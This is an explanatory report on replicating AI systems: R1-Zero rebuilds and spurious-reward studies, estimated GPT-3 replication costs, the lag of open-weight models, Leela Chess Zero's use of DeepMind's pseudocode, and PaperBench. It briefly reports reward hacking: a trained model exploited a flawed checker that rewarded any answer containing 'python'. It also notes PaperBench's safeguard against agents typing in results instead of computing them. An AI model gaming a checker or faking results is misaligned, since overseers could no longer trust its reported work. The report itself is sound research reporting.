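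Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues attribute it to the clipping rule. Random rewards push each token up about as often as down, but clipping affects the two directions unequally. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping doesn't stop it from rising, but the lower limit still restricts how far it can fall. Training therefore strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a useful tendency to write its reasoning as computer code, without running it, and the share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%.

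Part of the gain has a simpler explanation. Liu and colleagues found that removing the template alone raised this model's MATH-500 score from 50.6% to 69.0%, nearly as much as the random rewards did. The two teams used different test set-ups, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a related objection after comparing the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that training should at least beat the score a model gets when its prompt includes a few worked examples, since adding those requires no training.

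Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had seen the test problems before. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, % | Qwen2.5-7B, % | Llama-3.1-8B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
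| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only part of each problem. It failed to complete any problems published after its release, which is strong evidence that the older ones were in its training data.

Wu and colleagues then built a clean test from randomly generated arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps. After training on 700 such problems with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards did not reliably improve the model, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. They concluded that random rewards had only helped Qwen recall memorized answers.

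The arithmetic experiment supports the narrower claim that random rewards teach nothing new. It is weaker evidence that memorisation explains the whole effect on MATH-500, because long arithmetic may give a model less opportunity to use habits such as writing code. In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues reported in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards also improved Llama models, which had hardly memorised MATH-500. They also dispute Shao and colleagues' explanation. By their analysis, clipping makes a model more certain of its answers but provides no useful learning signal, and greater certainty does not always help. They cite other researchers who found that random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes did harm.

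The disagreement continued with *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that the prompt can bring out a useful ability that random updates then sometimes strengthen. That ability may or may not include remembered answers.

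These findings make the absolute scores less trustworthy, but DAPO's and Open-Reasoner-Zero's match with DeepSeek's 32B model still holds, because all three started from the same base model and would have benefited from the same memorized problems. Wu and colleagues mainly tested the 7-billion-parameter models, so their results don't show how much of AIME 2024 the 32-billion-parameter one had memorized. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 36.0% on AIME 2025, 12 points below its AIME 2024 score, is better evidence of real ability.

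If a base model improves with almost any reward, a team rebuilding R1-Zero could also have a seriously flawed reward program and hardly notice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward programs. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the program gave the wrong reward for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were wrong for 30% of the questions.

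Such flaws are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the correct one. Most checkers err by rejecting right answers, which mainly slows learning. A checker that accepts wrong answers is more dangerous if the model can discover how to trigger the error. In one arithmetic task, a deliberately flawed checker also rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of the problems right, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. DeepSeek's first report explained that the company rewarded correct answers and a set format, but DeepSeek did not release its checker, so rebuilders had to write and test their own.

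### The full-size run

None of the training runs described here repeated R1-Zero at its size of 671 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero only to study their answers. The largest models these groups trained had 32 billion parameters. The best of them, VAPO, scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero.

Model size probably accounts for much of that gap. Open-Reasoner-Zero's recipe reached 3.5% with 1.5 billion parameters, 17.9% with 7 billion and 48.1% with 32 billion. But the base models also differ in what they learned before reinforcement learning, so the trend can't be confidently extended to DeepSeek-V3-Base. It is also unclear whether a full-size run would need the same fixes. A stronger base model finds right answers to hard questions more often, which gives plain GRPO more to learn from, but it also answers more of the easy questions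 correctly on every attempt, and these provide no training signal.

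## Estimates of what rebuilding GPT-3 cost and what delayed it

In case studies that Rethink Priorities published in late 2022, Ben Cottier tried to estimate how much of the two years between GPT-3's paper and OPT-175B was due to a lack of money, skilled people, code or interest. Training logs and ablations don't show how much each of these contributed.

### How Cottier made his estimates

Cottier studied nine language models in detail: GPT-3, six models of similar or greater ability, and two weaker ones. He also searched for every "GPT-3-like" model (an ordinary language model trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute) announced by September 2022. He found 13, including GPT-3.

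Cottier took dates, costs and team sizes from papers, asked people who had trained such models, and filled the gaps with his own judgement. For most of his estimates, he gives a range that he thinks is 90% likely to contain the true value. When he couldn't calculate a range, he chose one he would be willing to bet on. He warns on the front page of his database that it is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable.

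### The cost of the two training runs

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

The totals in the second row depend on Cottier's assumption that a whole project uses about three times as much compute as its final run, with a range of two to five. He based this assumption on intuition and the opinion of one researcher in the industry.

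Cottier attributes most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run to better chips. OpenAI's V100s could each perform 125 trillion operations a second, and Meta's A100s could perform 312 trillion for a similar rent. He added in a later comment that Meta had reported using 47% of its chips' top speed, compared with 21% for OpenAI. At those rates, each A100 performed 147 trillion useful operations a second and each V100 performed 26 trillion. That is a ratio of 5.6, which accounts for most of the difference in cost. He was unsure how far to trust the percentages, since a developer might report an average, a single reading or the best one.

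His figure for OPT-175B's final run is probably too low, because he assumed 33 days of training, which allows for no interruptions, and the run took 63. At the Google Cloud price he used, about $2.92 an hour per chip, 992 A100s would cost $2.3 million for 33 days, or $1.4 million with the discount for a one-year commitment, which is almost exactly his range. Renting them for 63 days would have cost between $2.8 and $4.4 million, making the run about three to four times cheaper than GPT-3's rather than seven. GPT-3's run may also have had costly interruptions, but OpenAI has not published a log.

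By the time Meta released OPT-175B, there was a cheaper way to match GPT-3. In March 2022 DeepMind published a formula that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The formula gives an error of 2.00 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters would reach the same error after training on 1.17 trillion tokens. This training would take 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute, assuming six operations per parameter per token. He put the cost at $290,000 on a developer's own chips, or $960,000 on rented ones.

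Two models with the same predicted error can still differ on particular tasks. The smaller model would also fail Cottier's test of replication, which requires the same architecture. But within two years of GPT-3's paper, someone who only wanted GPT-3's abilities would have done better to train a smaller model than to copy its published size.

### How expertise can substitute for money

An experienced team needs less compute for the same result because it wastes less. Cottier expressed this in a simple model:

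budget = C × K × D ÷ U

- C is what the final run would cost on rented chips working at top speed. GPT-3 needed 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and an A100 cost $0.0026 per 10¹⁵ operations, so C is about $816,000.
- K is the project's total compute divided by the compute of its final run. A team that gets everything right the first time has a K close to 1.
- D is the price the team pays as a share of the normal rent. Cottier used 0.63 for a one-year commitment and 0.3 for a team that owns its chips.
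- U is the share of the chips' top speed that the team achieves.

He combined the last three into a "talent factor", U ÷ (K × D). Dividing $816,000 by a team's budget gives the factor it needs:

| Compute budget | Factor needed | A team that would qualify | Who could manage it, in Cottier's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | 50% of top speed, half of all compute in the final run, its own chips (0.83) | Only the top AI labs |
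| $3 million | 0.27 | 40% of top speed, a quarter in the final run, chips at 35% of the normal rent (0.29) | A start-up with $10 million and four engineers with a year's experience each |
| $10 million | 0.082 | 30% of top speed, a fifth in the final run, a one-year rental (0.095) | Four people with two years' experience between them |

Cottier's headline estimates are more cautious than the figures in the table. He estimates that replicating GPT-3 by May 2022 for about $2 million ($0.5–5 million) would have taken the talent and hardware of the top three to seven labs. With $10 million ($3–30 million), the four people in the table's last row could have done it. He was 70% confident that the model is broadly right, allowing for an error of up to a factor of two.

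The factor depends on more than talent. D depends mainly on whether a team's employer owns a data centre, and U depends on the chips and software as well as the people. By the reported figures, OpenAI's engineers had a lower U than EleutherAI's volunteers, who reached 37.5% with newer chips and better public software.

EleutherAI's project also provides a test of the model. Its final run used two-thirds of the project's compute, so K was 1.5. With a one-year rental, its factor would have been 0.375 ÷ (1.5 × 0.63), or about 0.40. With that factor, the model predicts that EleutherAI could have rebuilt GPT-3 for $2.1 million, a budget that Cottier thought would be enough only for leading labs. The prediction is probably too optimistic. Stella Biderman, one of the project's main contributors, told Cottier that the group had learned a lot from its earlier models and had probably been lucky to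 need so little testing. A model nine times as large would also have brought new problems. The result also depends heavily on K, which a team can't know until its project is over.

### Which obstacles mattered most

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and expertise as the second. He considers data and new ideas minor obstacles because text is cheap to collect and developers had published most of the important ideas.

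He supports the ranking partly by comparing costs. He estimates that projects to build a GPT-3-like model spent, on average, 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (3 to 81 times). Collecting GPT-3's raw text would have cost about $660,000, and total compute cost 31 times that amount (7 to 97 times).

Cost is a fair way to compare compute with data, but it works poorly for expertise because few people had trained models of this size, and a group that could afford their salaries might still have failed to hire them. Cottier acknowledges this, and his estimates show how hard expertise is to judge. In one post he is 65% confident that EleutherAI could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 with enough compute, but in another he calls this only "more than 20% likely".

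He also estimated the effect of OpenAI's decisions about what to publish:

| Decision | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did not release its training code | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months (one to six) and OPT-175B by two weeks (one to six) |
| OpenAI did not release its data or the code to process it | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks (one to ten) |
| OpenAI published its hyperparameters | Saved a rebuilder 8% of total compute (1 to 20%) |

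If these estimates are right, withholding the code and data delayed EleutherAI by about three of the 20 months between GPT-3's paper and GPT-NeoX-20B, and withholding the code delayed Meta by two weeks out of 23 months. The evidence behind the figures is thin. Cottier based EleutherAI's two-month figure mainly on the fact that its volunteers had worked on their code for more than a year, mostly part-time. He also gives inconsistent estimates of how much time the published hyperparameters saved EleutherAI, with one month in the summary from Rethink Priorities and two weeks in his detailed post.

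Meta's 23 months can be divided more reliably, using the dates of its training run:

- About 17 months passed between GPT-3's paper and the start of Meta's project in October 2021.
- Designing and training the model took 11 weeks.
- Another four months passed before Meta published the result.

Compute doesn't convincingly explain the first 17 months of the delay, because Meta could have spent $12 million on a training run, even though a university or a small start-up could not. Falling chip prices and better public software made the project easier during that time, but Meta may have had other priorities. Cottier's ranking therefore describes the obstacles for smaller groups better than those for large companies.

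### Attention at DeepMind and Google

Similarly, Cottier concludes that DeepMind and Google had lacked the insight rather than the means. DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's paper. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM, and Cottier suggests that it had paid less attention to large language models.

The evidence for this comes largely from two people. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind had already begun building larger language models before GPT-3, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that labs like Google clearly had the resources to build such a model even before OpenAI, but she did not know whether it would have been a priority. She also said that GPT-3 impressed researchers as engineering but did not surprise them, which fits less well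 with the idea that Google had missed something.

Cottier ranks publicity first among the factors that sped up the rebuilds, followed by sponsored compute and open-source training tools. The GPT-3 paper attracted little public attention. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2% of their later peak for about six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July 2020 when early users of OpenAI's API posted examples of what the model could do. OpenAI had kept the weights private, but letting people use the model publicized the result much more effectively than the paper had.

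Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a range of one to 18. He started by asking how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than experts would have expected, and averaged three answers:

| Basis | Months early | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in the compute of typical AI systems | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, adjusted because leading systems are usually well above it | 2 | 50% |
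| A remark by one researcher at an AI safety lab | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 11 months. He then lowered it to six months by intuition, because of Turc's comments and because the large labs had been interested in language models since 2018. The first two answers use the same data but differ by almost two years, so the final figure depends mostly on the weights he chose.

### One original and one doubtful copy

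All these estimates concern one original model, GPT-3, and the comparison of costs and dates relies on one copy, OPT-175B. Cottier later doubted that OPT-175B successfully replicated GPT-3. If it didn't, a faithful copy took at least 23 months, and the $1.7 million paid for a weaker model.

The starting date is uncertain too. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 seven months before it published the paper. By that estimate, OPT-175B finished training about 26 months after GPT-3. He thinks OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner and DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months sooner, and that both waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

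A reader asked Cottier how much his conclusions depended on choosing GPT-3. He roughly estimated that if his cases did not generalise at all, his probabilities for broader claims would change by an average of 20 percentage points, enough to lower a 70% forecast to about 50%.

Two other systems offer some support for Cottier's emphasis on compute. GPT-2 needed about a hundredth of GPT-3's compute, and he thinks this is one reason why withholding GPT-3 worked better than withholding GPT-2. Smaller developers also quickly matched the image generator DALL-E 2. One of their systems, Stable Diffusion, took about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and used chips about six times as efficient, so Cottier estimates that it was roughly 36 times cheaper to train. But OpenAI eventually released GPT-2's weights and offered GPT-3 only through an API, so compute was not the only difference between those two.

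### Two forecasts

In late 2022 Cottier predicted that about 20 more developers would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024. He reasoned as follows:

1. About 10 developers had done so in the first two years.
2. DeepMind's formula had cut the cost to a third. Because large budgets are much rarer than small ones, he guessed that this would put such a model within reach of ten times as many developers, or 100.
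3. Most of them would lack the expertise, so he reduced the number to 20.

This forecast is hard to check because many developers don't publish how much compute they used. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main models with downloadable weights. Those released from 2023 to August 2024 come from Meta and two newer developers, Mistral and DeepSeek. That is far fewer than 20, but the list leaves out closed models and less prominent releases. Cottier's threshold of 10²³ FLOP also became easy to reach, since a model with only 7 billion parameters passes it after training on 2.4 trillion tokens. The forecast of 20 therefore seems plausible and may even be too low.

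Cottier's other forecast, to which he gave a probability of 70%, was that the three leading developers at the time, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less about their language models. In all nine of his cases, the developers had published details of architecture, hyperparameters and training process. OpenAI broke with that practice in March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, training data and compute.

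Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that restrictions on information about how models are built and run threaten the conclusions scientists can draw from studying them. This supports Cottier's forecast, although it is not a count of what each company published before and after 2022.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

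Researchers now regularly measure how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. They usually take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open-weight models on 3 December 2026 with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

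The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single scale, its Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI found four months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly. Other measures give different results:

| Measure | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
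| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine benchmarks with public questions | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight benchmarks with private questions | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking and other cyber skills | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Length of tasks that models can complete | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

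The two rows on public and private questions come from *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks. The estimate for cyber skills comes from the UK AI Security Institute, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The figure for task length comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

The lag is about twice as long on private questions as on public ones. Developers of open models may have trained on public test questions or prepared for similar ones, which would make their models look better on public benchmarks than they are. The two sets of benchmarks also test different skills, which could also explain the difference.

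A single release can change the lag quickly. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at almost 10 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 the following month, and Raschka puts that model only 130 days behind. All these figures count from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

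### Why catching up is not the same as rebuilding

Even in GPT-3's time, catching up with a leading model was much faster than copying it, so these figures do not show that rebuilding one now takes three or four months instead of 23. DeepMind had a better model within seven months, and Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models that predated OPT-175B and were not replication attempts. Their developers chose larger models, other languages or new training methods, probably because a new result brings more attention and customers than a copy.

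To match Claude Fable 5.1's score, Moonshot did not have to know how Anthropic trained it. A company can catch up through its own research, with more compute, or by training on the outputs of stronger models. A short lag is therefore little evidence of how much developers learn from one another's papers. The lag could stay short even if the leading companies published nothing, as long as their competitors had enough money and skilled people.

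Others also cannot learn how to train a model from its weights alone. Lambert uses "open source" only for models released with their training data and code, such as EleutherAI's Pythia and Marin's models. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Anyone who wanted to rebuild one of those models would have to find or guess part of its data, as GPT-3's rebuilders did.

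## Help from outside the paper: authors' answers, leaks and hired staff

Rebuilders can also get missing details from the people who made the original system. DeepMind's researchers answered questions about AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero on public forums, and in December 2018 they published pseudocode, an outline of the program written almost like runnable code. Those exchanges and the rebuilders' notes on what they learned from them are still online, whereas help from former employees or leaked files would leave far fewer traces.

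### DeepMind's question session

David Silver and Julian Schrittwieser, who had both worked on AlphaGo Zero, answered questions on Reddit soon after DeepMind announced the program. By 19 October 2017, the day after the announcement, the Go forum member pookpooi (2017) had repeated one of their answers in *AlphaGo second paper released*, that AlphaGo gave White a 55% chance of winning under Chinese rules.

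One popular question in the session was why the training was so stable. A program that learns only from games against itself can forget how to handle strategies it has stopped using. The writer gwern, who complained that the paper hardly addressed this problem, discussed it with Silver and Anthony. Silver attributed the stability to the search, whose choices the network learns to copy.

Thomas Anthony, who had developed a similar method for another game, added that his own training stayed stable when he replaced all the training games in every round, left out the random noise that AlphaGo Zero adds to its search, or stopped rotating and reflecting the board. A rebuilder might therefore not need to worry about these three details, although Anthony's results came from a different program.

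Pascutto wondered on the Go programmers' mailing list whether the network needed 17 grids of input just to check for ko, a rule against repeating an earlier position. Silver told another questioner that a different number of past positions would probably work too. He explained that ko requires some history, and that recent moves also show the network where its opponent is concentrating. The last grid shows which colour the network is playing, which matters because White receives extra points for moving second.

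Silver declined to release the code, which he called "prohibitively intricate". Pascutto had rebuilt the network by 20 October and kept all 17 grids, so the session probably saved him little time. Some larger questions stayed open for longer. The University of Alberta course notes *what we don't know* include two: how many machines trained AlphaGo Zero, and whether its network started from values learned by the earlier AlphaGo.

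Readers worked out some unclear points among themselves. One was the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program chooses among the moves it has searched. If the search tried move *a* N(a) times out of N, the program plays it with a probability proportional to:

(N(a) ÷ N)^(1 ÷ temperature)

At a temperature of 1, AlphaGo Zero plays each move with a probability proportional to how often its search tried that move. As the temperature approaches 0, it plays the most-tried move. In *AlphaGo Zero self-play temperature* (7 November 2017), Begué and uurtamo helped a confused reader who had expected the temperature to change gradually. Begué agreed with the reader that AlphaGo Zero used only these two extremes, and guessed that the code allowed values in between that DeepMind never used.

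*Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, another open rebuild, had trouble with the same setting, the temperature. Its developer learned in Leela Chess Zero's chat room that the temperature affects only which move the program plays. Suppose the search tried three moves 60, 30 and 10 times. At a temperature near 0, the program always plays the first, but the network still learns to predict 60%, 30% and 10%. The AlphaGo Zero paper uses the symbol π for both sets of probabilities, which he found misleading. Facebook's team had also found the paper unclear on this point.

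### What the 2018 pseudocode corrected

DeepMind published its full AlphaZero paper in December 2018, a year after the first version. The chess writer Albert Silver reported in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (2018) that the paper came with sample code to help others implement the method. By then Leela Chess Zero's volunteers had been rebuilding AlphaZero for 11 months.

Leela Chess Zero's developers had struggled to set the exploration constant, which controls how readily the search tries unfamiliar moves. The project's *Leela in December* (2019) calls it one of the "crucial details" missing from DeepMind's first paper. The developers thought the value in one early training run was too low, so they raised it to 5.0 in the next run, which never really worked. They then kept 5.0 but added a technique called policy sharpening to counteract its effects. They had just begun to test other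 values when DeepMind's new paper appeared.

The project listed three discoveries as the most important:

| Setting | Leela Chess Zero before the paper | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant | 5.0 | 2.4, by the project's reckoning |
| Random choice of moves in training games | throughout the game | only for each player's first 15 moves |
| Value of a move the search has not tried | estimated from the current position | a loss |

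The pseudocode also showed that AlphaZero kept its most recent one million games for training, a number Facebook's team had not found in the first paper.

Matthew Lai, a co-author of the paper, answered questions about it on the chess programming forum TalkChess. Posting as matthewlai (2018) in *Alphazero news*, he said that releasing the real program would take a lot of work, because it depended on Google's internal systems, and would add little scientific value. He considered the ideas more important than the code, and said DeepMind had published the pseudocode so that others could easily replicate the ideas.

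A Leela Chess Zero developer who posts as crem noticed that the paper and the pseudocode seemed to disagree. The paper described choosing training moves in proportion to how often the search had tried them and mentioned no limit, while the pseudocode stopped doing this after 30 moves, counting both players' moves. Lai confirmed the limit. In the same day's discussion (Laskos, Desevac and matthewlai, 2018, *Alphazero news*), Pascutto wrote that this difference would "explain a lot about Leela Chess Zero's endgame problems".

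The problem arose because a program that picks moves at random sometimes blunders. Suppose a player can draw an endgame by defending correctly for 50 moves, but has a 2% chance of making a losing mistake on each move. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 64%. The side with the advantage wins most of these games, so the network learns to treat a drawn endgame as a winning one. Leela Chess Zero's developers had allowed random choices throughout the game because they thought DeepMind's later paper called for it. The earlier AlphaGo Zero paper had limited random choices to the first 30 moves.

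Lai also explained that AlphaZero's search uses a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0 is a loss, so the pseudocode's value of 0 for untried moves treats them as losses. A reader would naturally take it to mean a draw, because the paper scored a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. Lai said that DeepMind used this wider scale only for training the network. Pascutto replied that he had first assumed, correctly, that the scale ran from 0 to 1, but changed it after other people pointed to DeepMind's papers.

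The scale affects the exploration constant as well. In the pseudocode, c grows slowly with the number of tries:

c = 1.25 + ln((1 + total tries + 19,652) ÷ 19,652)

In a training search of 800 tries, c rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29. On the wider scale c must double, so 1.25 becomes 2.5, close to the 2.4 that Leela Chess Zero reported. A developer who copied 1.25 without knowing the scale would have halved exploration.

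Leela Chess Zero's developers tested the new information until about 17 December. They concluded that AlphaZero's settings were good and policy sharpening was bad, but that changing settings mid-run made results hard to interpret. The project had gone almost six months without a stronger network, and volunteers were leaving, so the developers stopped experimenting and focused on producing the best network they could for the Top Chess Engine Championship.

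The *Alphazero Primer* in Leela Chess Zero's manual keeps the project's own rule for untried moves. It also describes AlphaZero's default value for these moves as a draw, despite Lai's explanation.

This is the strongest evidence that help from an original's authors mattered to a rebuild, because the developers recorded what they had believed before and what they learned. It is harder to say how much the help strengthened the program. Leela Chess Zero was already advancing through the championship's lower divisions with an older network. The day after the paper appeared, Laskos estimated that the program needed about 2.5 times AlphaZero's relative hardware to get similar results, while another forum member thought the two were about equally strong. The developers were also testing a new network design that month, so the later wins against Stockfish can't be credited to DeepMind's settings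 alone.

People rebuilding the program needed its settings as well as its method, but others could easily miss the value of these details. On Reddit, gwern found "no important differences" between the new paper and the old one, which was a fair description of the method.

### Former staff and leaks

People who build a system can take their knowledge to another laboratory, but there is little public evidence that this happened in the rebuilds of AlphaGo Zero or GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper shares no authors with the papers on OPT-175B and GPT-NeoX-20B, and the AlphaGo Zero paper shares none with the ELF OpenGo paper. This is a weak test, because a new employee can give advice without becoming an author, and former colleagues can talk privately. The documented moves are between other kinds of projects. For example, developers of NVIDIA's and Microsoft's training software helped with BLOOM.

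Hugging Face, the company running the Open-R1 project, had an unusual connection to the original work because its engineer Lewis Tunstall was one of the referees for DeepSeek's Nature article. A referee can ask for the information a rebuilder lacks, although it is unclear which of DeepSeek's additions Tunstall requested. Most other groups had to wait until September 2025 for those additions, almost four months after Hugging Face had matched DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model.

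There is even less evidence about leaks. In his summary for Rethink Priorities, Cottier says he left out leaks by staff and espionage because they "don't seem to have been relevant so far" to the spread of models like GPT-3. He focused on publication, replication and small improvements to existing methods, which he found were the most common routes and the easiest to identify. This choice of scope doesn't establish that no leaks occurred. A company that had used stolen code would have good reason to hide it, and researchers who rely on papers and interviews would probably not find out.

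Cottier still took the future risk seriously. He recommended that leading developers spend more on information security and discuss privately with one another how to avoid disclosing important ideas.

### From o1 to R1 without a published method

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering, but it did not publish the algorithm, data or settings, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning. DeepSeek matched o1 with R1 four months later.

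DeepSeek published GRPO, the algorithm it later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1. o1 showed that reinforcement learning could produce a much better reasoning model, which may have encouraged DeepSeek to put more chips and people into the same approach. If so, o1 affected DeepSeek much as GPT-3 had affected DeepMind, which was already working on larger language models.

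Researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Those outputs could have given DeepSeek worked examples and reduced the computation it needed, but they would not have revealed OpenAI's training method.

DeepSeek told Nature's referees that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, but its denial does not rule out indirect help from AI-written web pages in the base model's training data.

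Scientific American asked two outside researchers about the denial. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found it as convincing as anything a publication could offer. Tunstall said he could not completely rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them.

The replications support Tunstall's point about the recipe. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reinforcement learning model by rewarding correct answers, without training on examples from a stronger reasoning model. But both started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which may also have learned from AI-written text. They also show only that DeepSeek would not have needed OpenAI's reasoning examples to get results of this kind, not whether it used them. Outsiders could check that more directly if they had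 R1's training data.

### PaperBench: rebuilding with the authors' clarifications

The Go and GPT-3 rebuilds differed in their budgets, staff and contact with the original developers, so it is hard to compare them. Researchers at OpenAI created a more uniform test. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked AI agents, programs that can write and run code on their own, to rebuild 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference. The test works like this:

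1. The agent receives the paper and a list of clarifications from its authors. It can search the internet but must not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication.
2. It has up to 12 hours and one GPU to write a program that repeats the paper's experiments.
3. The testers run this program on a fresh machine, so that they can tell real results from numbers the agent has simply typed in.
4. A language model grades the work against a detailed list of requirements, which the agent never sees.

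The testers wrote each list with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. The 20 lists contain 8,316 requirements of three kinds: the agent has written the right code, the code has run, and the results match the paper's. More important requirements carry more weight. If an experiment has one requirement of each kind, with weights of 1, 1 and 2, an agent that writes and runs the code but gets the wrong result scores 50%. The grading model agreed with human experts on about 83% of requirements.

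These were the first average scores, in per cent:

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up in which the agent cannot stop early |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | – |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |

Most models often stopped early, either because they thought they had finished or because they had met a problem they could not solve. The second set-up also told the agents to work in small steps. This set-up helped OpenAI's models and hurt Claude, so these scores measure the set-up as well as the model. The agents' submitted programs ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the testers allowed 12 hours.

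For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight machine learning PhD students and graduates. Three people tried to replicate each of four papers, and after a week only the best of the three continued. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. o1 led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

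The comparison somewhat favours the humans. They were assigned papers they felt confident about, and their score was the best of three attempts, while o1's was an average. Even so, they met less than half of the weighted requirements in two days, although they had the authors' clarifications and could use AI assistants. A perfect score may be an unreasonable standard, though, since the testers found that the authors' own code was often incomplete or had bugs.

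PaperBench does not measure how much the clarifications helped, because everyone received them. Testing the same agents with and without the clarifications would show this. The testers prepared clarifications for all 20 papers, which suggests that even leading conference papers commonly leave something unclear, although some entries only told the agents which parts of a paper they could ignore.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published these scores on Code-Dev, a shorter version of PaperBench that grades only the code and does not check whether it runs or gives the right results:

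| Model | PaperBench Code-Dev, % |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 |

These figures are best compared with o1's 43.4% on Code-Dev in 2025, not the humans' 41.4% on the full test. Even that comparison is rough, because Qwen used a different grading model and o1 used the set-up that prevented early stopping. Scores on Code-Dev and the full test are only weakly related. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results that would match a Code-Dev score of 93% to about 47% on the full test. The line is based on a much weaker model, so today's agents could score considerably higher than 47%.

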